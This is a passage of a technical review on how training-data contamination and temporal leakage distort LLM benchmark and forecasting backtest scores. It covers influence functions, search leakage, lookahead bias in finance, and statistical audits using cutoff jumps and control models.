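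An influence function estimates how that probability would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. The calculation uses gradients, which record how much a quantity changes when each of the model's weights changes a little:

influence ≈ −(gradient of the answer's log-probability)ᵀ × (G + λI)⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the document)

Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a document, which is why there is a minus sign. If that movement also makes the answer more likely, the document has a positive influence. The matrix G accounts for how sensitive the model's output is to changes in different weights, and adding the small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

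The researchers ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer:

| Rank of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| In the top three | 40 of 40 (100%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The difference is large even for 40 papers. It fits with a model relying less on the original paper when someone has turned its contents into a new kind of question. But a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, so the source document would probably rank highly just because the texts overlap. The ranking doesn't show that the model remembered the answer, and the researchers don't report how often it answered correctly.

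The model-written questions still had some connection to their sources. The source paper ranked first for 7 in 40 questions, while a paper chosen at random would rank first once in 10,000 cases. But the sample may make sources look more influential than they are, because the full training data contains many more documents on the same topics.

The 40 papers were certainly in the training data, but in the main test, scores on the type of question written from them did not drop after the cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of a drop as evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

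### Changes in difficulty

A benchmark's items can become harder or easier over time even if their source stays the same. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) tested models on 256 LeetCode problems released after July 1, 2024. The accuracy of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max varied similarly from month to month, which the researchers attribute mainly to changing difficulty. GPT-4o's training cutoff was October 2023, so all the problems were new to it.

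*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found larger swings. Over a few contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating fell by nearly 600 points to around 1400, and o4-mini-high's fell from above 2300 to around 1900. The researchers say changes in contest style may have contributed.

Evaluators can compare items of similar difficulty, but this divides the data into small groups. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings. It sorted 40 tasks by difficulty and by whether the findings came out before or after the model's cutoff. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on the earlier easy tasks and 42.1 on the later ones, but it did better on the later medium and hard tasks than on the earlier ones. The groups are too small to establish contamination or rule it out.

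Difficulty ratings also don't capture everything about a problem. Roberts and colleagues found that the typical input in Codeforces' public tests grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Longer inputs may be harder to handle, and a problem's rating may not reflect this.

Identical scores on old and new items don't show that the old ones were absent from the training data, because a strong model may solve both. On SWE-bench Verified, *BenchChecker* (2026) found that removing contamination lowered the scores of 2023 models by 42.5%, but those of 2025 models by only 5.2%. It attributes this to better generalization by newer models. If so, comparing scores from before and after the cutoff will become a less sensitive test as models improve, even if contamination stays just as common.

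### Wrong dates and later training data

An error in the assumed cutoff date tends to make a real drop look smaller. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems it has seen and 40% of those it hasn't. With the correct date, its score drops by 20 points. If the assumed date is too early and 40 of 100 supposedly new problems were in the training data, the model scores 48% on the later group, and the drop shrinks to 12 points. A date that is too late also tends to shrink the drop, because it puts unseen problems in the earlier group.

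Post-training on newer data, as with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, can cause the same error even if the declared pretraining date is correct. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after the model's declared cutoff.

Rewording test items may lower scores even without contamination. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared scores on original and reworded items. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, even models they treated as uncontaminated scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version. Comparing scores on items from before and after the cutoff can still work if rewording makes both groups harder by the same amount, but evaluators have to check this on a model that has seen neither group.

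Models know more about subjects close to their cutoff for legitimate reasons. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this recency effect from leaked answers, so better dates and matched difficulty can't solve the problem.

### Puzzling-Bench and the shortage of new items

Later cutoffs leave fewer new items for comparison. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's January 2025 cutoff left only 20% of the problems uncontaminated. When *CurveShift* (2026) kept only LiveCodeBench results on problems newer than the model, about 15% remained. Xiao and Cheng examined 12 models on 11 benchmarks and found that for nine of the benchmarks, all 12 models were recent enough to have seen the items.

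For the newest models, hardly any test questions date from after the training cutoff. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles posted on Puzzling Stack Exchange between 2014 and June 2026. They used May 1, 2026 as the dividing line, and 254 of the puzzles were posted after it. Most of those had images or were unsuitable for other reasons, so only 56 are in the main evaluation set of 255.

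Three of the nine models have a declared cutoff of June 2026, so their training data may include the later puzzles. The table compares scores on puzzles from 2020 or earlier with scores on puzzles from May and June 2026:

| Model | 2020 or earlier | May–June 2026 | Change, points | Cutoff in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | −10.0 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | −6.0 | Yes |
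| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% | −7.6 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% | −10.1 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% | −7.7 | No |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | −24.5 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | −18.4 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | −15.8 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% | −10.0 | No |

All nine models did worse on the new puzzles, but the standard error is about eight points, so only the three largest drops can be distinguished from chance. Two of those were for Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5, whose declared cutoffs are in June. Scores fell by an average of 15 points for the three models with June cutoffs and 11 points for the other six. If memory of old puzzles caused the drops, the models with June cutoffs should have fallen less, because they might also have seen the new puzzles. It is therefore at least as plausible that the new puzzles were harder, although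 very few discussions of a June puzzle may have entered the training data before the cutoff.

Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations, and expect later releases of the website's data to help. But an evaluator would need about 380 puzzles from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop. At 56 suitable puzzles every two months, collecting 380 new ones would take more than a year, and by then the developers would probably have released newer models with later cutoffs.

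## Can forecasting be tested on events that have already happened?

Researchers can score a forecast only once they know the outcome, which may take months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Most researchers therefore run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before a chosen day, called the as-of date. The score means little if later information reaches the model through its training data, instructions, search results or the choice of questions.

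### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Suppose a researcher sets the as-of date to September 1, 2024 and asks whether an organization will win that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The model gives a 30% chance. The winner was an organization, Nihon Hidankyo, so the forecast scores (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A model trained on text about the announcement could answer 99% and score 0.0001.

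Researchers average the score over many questions, but the average depends on which questions they ask. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A low average may therefore just mean that most of the events were unlikely.

### Cutoffs, system prompts and the choice of questions

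The simplest safeguard is to ask only about events after the model's declared cutoff. But the training data can run past that date, as it may have for GPT-4o, and the system prompt can add later information. According to a copy that Paleka and colleagues cite, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app included the news that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

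Even the fact that a researcher is asking a question can give away the answer. For example, a backtest in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. A model that knows it is taking a backtest that year can work this out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another were predictable in this way. They recommend using only questions that would be settled by the time of the backtest whatever the answer, which leaves fewer questions.

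Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On the true-or-false questions that Dai and colleagues generated from daily news, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. One question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024.

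### Search results from after the as-of date

Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers usually limit the results by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January through September 2024, they got a page dated January 14 that mentioned the Nobel Prize. Correctly dated pages can also hint at later events, because today's search engine chooses and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

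El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each one, they collected about 100 pages that Google dated before the question opened. They used GPT-OSS-120B to grade how much each page revealed about the outcome, and its grades matched people's for 76% of a sample of 134 pages.

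For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer. For 41%, at least one page stated the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

Some of the pages had changed since publication. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date, such as one that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also suggest the answer to a question, as when the question is whether a US–Iranian war would break out by 2024 and a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 includes no war.

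To measure how leaked information affects forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its average Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked the most.

The improvement would probably be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page stated the answer. They also removed the harmless pages, which outnumbered the leaking ones by about 15 to 1. They recommend searching stored copies of the web from before the as-of date. This would prevent leaks from later edits, but it can't remove what the model learned in training.

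### Testing for lookahead bias in finance

Finance researchers say a forecasting test has lookahead bias when the forecast uses information from after the forecast date. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged this bias.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, December 2025) tests whether a model's forecasts track share prices more closely for the companies and days that the model seems to remember. The June 2026 revision uses Llama-3.3-70B, whose declared cutoff is December 2023, and 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 about 1,587 companies.

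The researchers give the model two prompts for each headline. In the first, they include the headline and ask whether the news is good (coded as 1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. In the second, they include only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the next trading day, and ask whether the price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The lookahead propensity is the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down".

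Kodak is an extreme case. Its shares rose by about 318% on July 29, 2020, after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

Gao and colleagues then estimate this equation, which also adjusts for differences between companies and between days:

next-day return = a × forecast + b × propensity + c × forecast × propensity

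The coefficient c measures how much more closely the forecasts track returns when the model seems to remember the outcome. The estimates were 0.141 for a and 0.162 for c, with a t-statistic of 3.64 for c, well above the level expected from chance. A forecast one step higher, for example good instead of neutral, was therefore associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher at a propensity of 0 and 0.30 points higher at a propensity of 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in propensity strengthened the link by 0.067 points, about 32% of the average effect. In a second test, on forecasts of companies' investment from 106,994 earnings calls, the corresponding figure was 12%.

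The model had clearly memorized some price movements. Its answers to the second prompt, which contained no news, predicted returns only on the half of days with the highest propensity. For dates in 2024, after the cutoff, it almost always answered "unknown".

Whether memory improved the forecasts is less certain. The days a model remembers tend to be days of large, widely reported price movements, when good or bad news may matter more. The 2024 data can't rule out this explanation. The estimate of c was not significant for that year, but the propensity was so close to 0 throughout that the test could hardly have found an effect. A better check would use a model trained only on earlier text to rate the same headlines. If its ratings were also more accurate on the days that Llama remembered, memory could not be the explanation.

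Memory can also make forecasts worse. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models often misremembered the outcomes of past events in politics and weather. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false memories harmed forecasts more than a lack of memory did. A backtest could therefore also understate how well a model would forecast new events.

### Tracing leaks in a model's stated reasons

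*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, February 2026) describes a method for finding leaked information in the reasons a model gives for each forecast. The method splits the reasons into individual claims and searches for the earliest date on which the public could have known each one. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the as-of date.

The method then weighs each claim by its Shapley value. This is the average change in the forecast from adding the claim, taken over every order in which one could add the claims. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance with no claims, 60% with claim A, 80% with claim B and 84% with both. Adding A raises the forecast by 10 points if A comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The value of B is 27. The leakage score is the leaked claims' share of the total:

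leakage score = sum of the sizes of the leaked claims' values / sum of the sizes of all the values

If only B is leaked, the score is 27/34, or 79%.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,769 yes-or-no questions. The outcomes of 1,942 questions came before all three models' cutoffs, and the other 827 came after them. The table shows the range of leakage scores across the models:

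| Method | Outcomes before the cutoffs | Outcomes after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Instruction, then the model reviews its own reasons | 0.8–1.7% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Date-limited web search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Search with a check of every claim (TimeSPEC) | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

With the instruction alone, the scores were at least five times higher when the models could have learned the outcomes, so the method seems to detect memory. The high scores for web search in the last column must come from the search results, because the models had no outcomes to remember. TimeSPEC, the researchers' system, searches again when it finds a leaked claim and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass the check.

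In another test, Qwen3.5-35B ranked groups of five stocks by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, as if forecasting at the start of that period. It scored 0.704 with the instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Random ordering would average 0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's memory of the pandemic. The score hardly changed for US Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings are a good guide to the outcome.

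The method's main weakness is that it checks only what the model writes. A model that has memorized an outcome can forecast it confidently, justify the forecast with older facts, and get a leakage score of zero. TimeSPEC has the same problem, because the model that makes the final forecast still has the later knowledge in its weights. Both are also expensive to run, because they need extra searches and the scoring method repeats each forecast with many combinations of claims.

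### Telling a model to ignore what it learned later

It is easy to instruct a model to answer as if its knowledge ended on the as-of date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The instruction worked for about 82.5% of questions about facts, such as who was president, and 70.0% of questions about the meanings of words.

The success rate was only 19.2% when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. Forecasting most resembles these indirect questions. Two reasoning models did better on them, with success rates of 70% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48% to 53% for OpenAI's o3.

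Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, added two short steps before the answer. The model first restates its simulated cutoff, then recalls relevant facts from before that date, along with their years. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer to the indirect questions:

| Model | Instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | With both recall steps |
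|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning can make a model bring up related facts from after the cutoff. Even with the recall steps, the models failed on 30% to 41% of the questions. The rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* uses a looser measure, which counts any change of answer as a success. By that measure, the same instruction worked on GPT-4o for 14% of the indirect questions in that paper and 57% of those in Asai and colleagues' paper. One likely reason is that Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a simulated cutoff.

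They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had occurred, with simulated cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The recall steps raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. Knowledge of an event may also still influence the model's forecasts even if the model denies the event on request.

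The instruction also depends on the model being able to tell what happened before a given date. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, found that GPT-4.1 put ten US presidents in the right order in only 36% of trials. Models with extended reasoning made almost no mistakes, so they are better suited to following it.

### Masking company names

Another remedy is to hide which company a text is about. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes replacing company names in headlines with "Blahblahblah", but notes that other details can reveal the company. A headline about Kodak, for example, mentions a loan to make Covid-19 drug ingredients, which could be enough for a model to recognize the company.

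Removing more details also removes legitimate information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that an announcement can be worse news if it comes from a retailer close to bankruptcy, and a model can't take that into account if it doesn't know the company. Researchers still use masking. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) masks names and price targets in analysts' reports, and also scores the unmasked reports to see how much difference masking makes.

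### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text from before the as-of date has no later knowledge to suppress. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a series of such models with cutoffs as early as 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events for testing.

The post-training data needs the same care, because a modern model may have written it. For each of their twelve yearly models, Yan and colleagues generated instructions from that year's web pages, using only words from the source page and common function words. Each round of pretraining took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

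The greater drawback is that these models are weaker. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a series with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. Their best 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and language, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size without a date limit. Leading commercial models are far more capable than either, so backtesting a date-limited model provides little evidence of how well commercial models forecast.

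Such models are more useful for measuring lookahead bias. Yan and colleagues had their models rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. When each rating came from the model for the year before the headline, a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure rose to 0.330 when the 2024 model rated all the headlines. Part of this increase may be because the 2024 model was slightly better overall, since it also scored higher on general tests than the earlier ones.

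Kelly and colleagues built share portfolios for 2014 to May 2020 by feeding their models' internal representations of each news article into a separate statistical method. They found no clear advantage from later training. Yan and colleagues instead asked the same family of models for ratings, and later training did improve the predictions. Asking for a judgment may therefore bring out more memory of the outcome, although the two tests also used different news and periods.

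### Questions that are still open

Asking only about events that haven't happened yet rules out any memory of the outcome. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by collecting forecasts of economic indicators before their official release. ForecastBench, the source of Zhang and colleagues' 827 later questions, selects new questions every two weeks. But researchers then have to wait for the outcomes, which backtests are meant to avoid. If a forecast is for several years ahead, the model that made it may no longer be in use when the outcome is known.

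Paleka and colleagues note that even on live questions, a model with web search can copy the current odds from a prediction market. Since May 2023, for example, people had been betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. Matching human forecasters on such a question is weak evidence of skill, so Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast.

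Many outcomes also depend on the same few events. A model that treated one result of the US presidential election as certain in September 2024 would have done very well or very badly on questions about 2025 policy, depending on who won. Researchers therefore need results from several separate periods to distinguish skill from luck.

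## Can memory of the answers be told apart from fresher knowledge?

A model's forecasting scores can fall after its training cutoff because it saw the answers to earlier questions in training (leakage) or because it legitimately knows more about the months close to the cutoff (recency). Only leakage makes a backtest misleading, but the two can look the same in the scores because both depend on the cutoff date.

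In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie start with a case in which the usual check gives false alarms. They asked each of five leading models to forecast ForecastBench questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after that model's declared cutoff. If those cutoffs are right, no model could have memorized an outcome. They then applied the usual check by splitting each model's questions at the median date and comparing the two halves.

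Each forecast's score was the crowd's Brier score (squared error) minus the model's, so a higher score meant a larger improvement over the crowd. Four of the five models (GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6) scored significantly higher on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would have reported leakage in all four.

The exception was MiniMax-M3, with a gap of 0.017. It has the latest cutoff, January 2026, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those months, the other four gaps shrank, leaving all five between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They conclude that the gap depends on the length of the period the questions cover, as expected if a model's knowledge slowly goes out of date.

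Memory of the outcomes did not cause the four gaps, but recency may not fully explain them either. The models answered many of the same questions, so a change in the questions or in the quality of the crowd's forecasts could have produced all four gaps at once.

### Why more scores do not help

Zhang and Stadie write the loss that an auditor observes as a difference:

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

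The honest loss is the loss the model would have if it used only legitimate information. Leakage is zero for questions settled after the cutoff and zero or more for earlier ones. The honest loss can vary with the date in any way, because nobody knows in advance how recency affects a given model.

Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it. These invented explanations all fit:

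| Explanation | Honest loss before the cutoff | Leakage | Observed loss before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency only | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Some of each | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Leakage only | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The general proof works the same way. If the observed loss before the cutoff is m, then for any t from 0 to 1, an honest loss of m + t(1 − m) minus leakage of t(1 − m) gives m. Every choice of t therefore predicts the same scores, so leakage could be anything from 0 to 1 − m, which is 0.88 in the example. Scoring more questions measures m, here 0.12, more precisely but doesn't narrow this range.

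The top of the range is unrealistic, because an honest loss of 1 would mean the model was certain and wrong every time. An auditor could reasonably assume the honest model would do no worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, which scores 0.25. The range would then shrink to between 0 and 0.13, but still include zero.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff are no more informative. A loss of 0.20 in both periods could mean that there was no leakage, or that the earlier questions were harder for the model and leakage lowered its loss on them to 0.20.

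Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu had proved a related result in 2025. As *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) summarizes it, once a model has memorized outcomes, no one can tell from its forecasts whether it could have predicted them otherwise. Zhang and Stadie add recency as a second factor, so comparing with questions from after the cutoff doesn't solve the problem.

### What partial memory is worth

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast part of the way from its honest value h towards the outcome y (1 or 0). The fraction w is 0 for no recall and 1 for complete recall:

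forecast = (1 − w)h + wy

The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from b = (h − y)² to (1 − w)²b. The difference is the inflation:

inflation = b − (1 − w)²b = b(1 − (1 − w)²)

If a model's honest forecast was 0.6 and the event happened, b is 0.16. Recall then has these effects:

| Recall, w | Forecast | Brier score | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0% |
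| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.130 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.078 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

Half recall removes three-quarters of the loss because the score squares the error. On a coding test graded pass or fail, the gain is only proportional to recall. For example, if a model would solve a problem 40% of the time and recalls the solution half the time, its pass rate rises to 70%, which is half the possible improvement.

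The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes. With half recall, the inflation is 0.61 for an event that the model would have given a 10% chance without leakage, but only 0.002 for one it would have given 95%. A few well-reported surprises can therefore distort a backtest more than hundreds of memorized but predictable results, so the share of questions that leaked is a poor measure of the distortion.

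The formula leaves out false memories, which move a forecast away from the truth. Other researchers have found that models often misremember past outcomes, so for real models the estimates reflect the net effect of correct and false memories.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

To separate leakage from recency, an auditor needs information from outside the backtest, which a reliable cutoff date can provide. Legitimate knowledge should change gradually from week to week, but memory of outcomes has to stop at the cutoff, so a sudden increase in loss at that date measures the leakage just before it. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

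The estimate assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff. A new type of question that month, or a change in difficulty, could produce a jump without any leakage. The estimate also can't measure leakage years before the cutoff unless the auditor can work out what the loss would have been then without leakage.

Two common situations make the jump too small. The training data may contain little about the last months before the cutoff, or some outcomes from just after the cutoff may have been almost settled beforehand, such as an election with one-sided polls. A model can forecast these outcomes well without any leakage.

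Thin coverage in the training data could matter a great deal here. Zhang and Stadie compare forecasts from the 90 days before the cutoff with forecasts from the 90 days after it. In Pęzik and colleagues' tests, the last drop in accuracy typically came about 90 days before the declared cutoff. For many models, the earlier window may therefore cover mostly events that are sparse in their training data.

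### Comparing with a clean control

An auditor can instead use a second model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. The control's scores also change between the two periods, but only for legitimate reasons, so the auditor subtracts that change:

leakage = change in the audited model's loss − change in the control's loss

Difference-in-differences estimates leakage by subtracting the control's rise in loss from the audited model's. If the audited model's loss rises from 0.12 in the earlier period to 0.20 in the later one, and the control's rises from 0.21 to 0.26, the estimated leakage is 0.08 − 0.05, or 0.03. Adding this to the audited model's earlier loss gives a corrected loss of 0.15. The control can be weaker overall because the method compares only changes in loss.

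Comparing the audited model with a control works only if recency affects both models equally. A control with much older or poorer knowledge may have no recency advantage to lose, and the method then counts the audited model's recency advantage as leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrate this with Qwen3.5-35B. They estimated its leakage at 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second estimate is higher, as expected, but neither is clearly above zero.

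To test whether the two models' scores rise and fall together, auditors need questions that are new to both, because the audited model may have memorized the answers to the earlier questions.

Models trained with yearly cutoffs provide controls that can't have seen later events. Yan and colleagues took ratings of company news from an older model that couldn't know the outcome, and found that the difference between its ratings and a newer model's also predicted share returns. For a 4-billion-parameter base model, the coefficient on the difference was 0.401 percentage points of next-day return, with a t-statistic of 10.98. However, the newer model may also have been better at judging news. All the news came from before its cutoff, so without a later period that neither model had seen, the comparison can't separate memory from skill.

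A control can also contain leaked information about the outcome. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. The public registry lists each trial's enrolment, which staff update after the outcome even though it looks like part of the original plan. This field provided about three-quarters of the above-chance skill of a standard statistical model that the researchers had meant to use as a memory-free control. The paper recommends comparing each registry entry with its original version and using outcomes from after the language model's cutoff.

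Zhang and Stadie also tried a method that uses neither a cutoff nor a control. They asked for each forecast in several wordings, averaged the answers and checked whether the averages tended to lean toward the correct answer but not far enough, as would be expected from partial recall. The method can't detect complete recall, which leaves no error to measure. Overconfidence also hides the signal, and on real models the result depended on how the researchers corrected for it. They therefore don't use the method to estimate leakage.

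### Test questions planted in the Hubble models

The best way to check a leakage estimate is to test it on a model with known leakage. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with added passages, including test questions and answers. They first removed existing copies of these passages, and randomly chose how many times to add each one, from 0 to 256.

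Zhang and Stadie used the published results on four tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande, for the largest pair. They subtracted the ordinary model's accuracy from the contaminated model's, then adjusted for a small difference between the two on questions that neither had seen:

| Copies of each question | Increase in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (reference) |
| 1 | +0.011 |
| 4 | +0.075 |
| 16 | +0.207 |
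| 64 | +0.380 |
| 256 | +0.403 |

Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The increase from one copy was too small to distinguish from chance in this pair. Wei and colleagues found that one copy raised accuracy on some tests when models were trained on only 100 billion tokens.

The ordinary model scored about equally well on all the groups of questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the rise. Because the researchers also chose the number of copies at random, the results are strong evidence that the copies caused it. The added passages made up only 0.016% of the larger training set.

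The contaminated models mostly learned the individual questions rather than the task. They showed no general improvement on unseen questions from the same tests and sometimes did worse. Training on one of WinoGrande's twin sentences made the models less accurate on the other. Models trained on reworded MMLU questions also failed to answer the originals.

The timing of the copies also mattered. In 1-billion-parameter models, questions that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory at the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter left more memory than questions spread throughout training.

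These numbers don't transfer directly to commercial models. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was trained on 40 times as much text as the largest Hubble models, which should weaken the effect of each copy. But Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorize from fewer copies. The Hubble tests also have no dates, so they can't show whether an auditor could tell leaked answers apart from more recent knowledge.

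### Twin models with planted outcomes

To add dates, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-Base on about 95 million tokens. Most of this was Wikipedia text, and the rest was invented news articles about forecasting questions settled before April 2026, the artificial cutoff. One copy got articles that stated the outcomes. The other got the same articles with the outcomes removed, so it gained background knowledge but no answers.

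The test covered 988 questions that the original model had not answered confidently and correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 articles. For questions with no articles, the twins' Brier scores differed by −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. One article improved the score of the twin with the answers by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063.

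The jump method also detected the planted leakage. Within 90 days of the artificial cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the twin with the answers and a non-significant 0.012 for the twin without them. At a date 120 days earlier, where no jump was expected, the estimate was −0.014.

This test of recency was easier than a real audit, though. The articles without outcomes improved the second twin's forecasts by 0.036 compared with the original model, but the twin's simple before-and-after gap was only 0.001, far below the gaps that caused the false alarms in the five leading models. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the jump method works when recency is strong enough to mislead the simpler check.

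The jump was also about twice as large as the true average inflation on the questions with articles, which was 0.024. Much of the excess arose as a side effect: 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the twin became more likely to answer "no" to everything. This hurt its forecasts little before the cutoff, when 17% to 18% of outcomes were "yes", but more afterwards, when 35.5% were. Zhang and Stadie therefore interpret a jump as the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, including harm to later forecasts, not as the amount to subtract from the score.

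The inflation formula predicted the gains only moderately well. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by how wrong the twin without the answers had been. The gain from 64 articles rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest. Across the two highest doses, the formula's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of ten groups. It overestimated the gain in the hardest group, where the model made less use of what it had learned.

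Sorting questions by their final error can exaggerate this pattern, because some forecasts were bad by chance. The researchers also sorted them by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. With 64 articles, the gains in the three groups were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053, so they were not concentrated in the most uncertain group, for which the formula had predicted 0.127. Auditors should be cautious about using the formula to predict which questions leakage will affect most.

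### Jumps on LiveCodeBench

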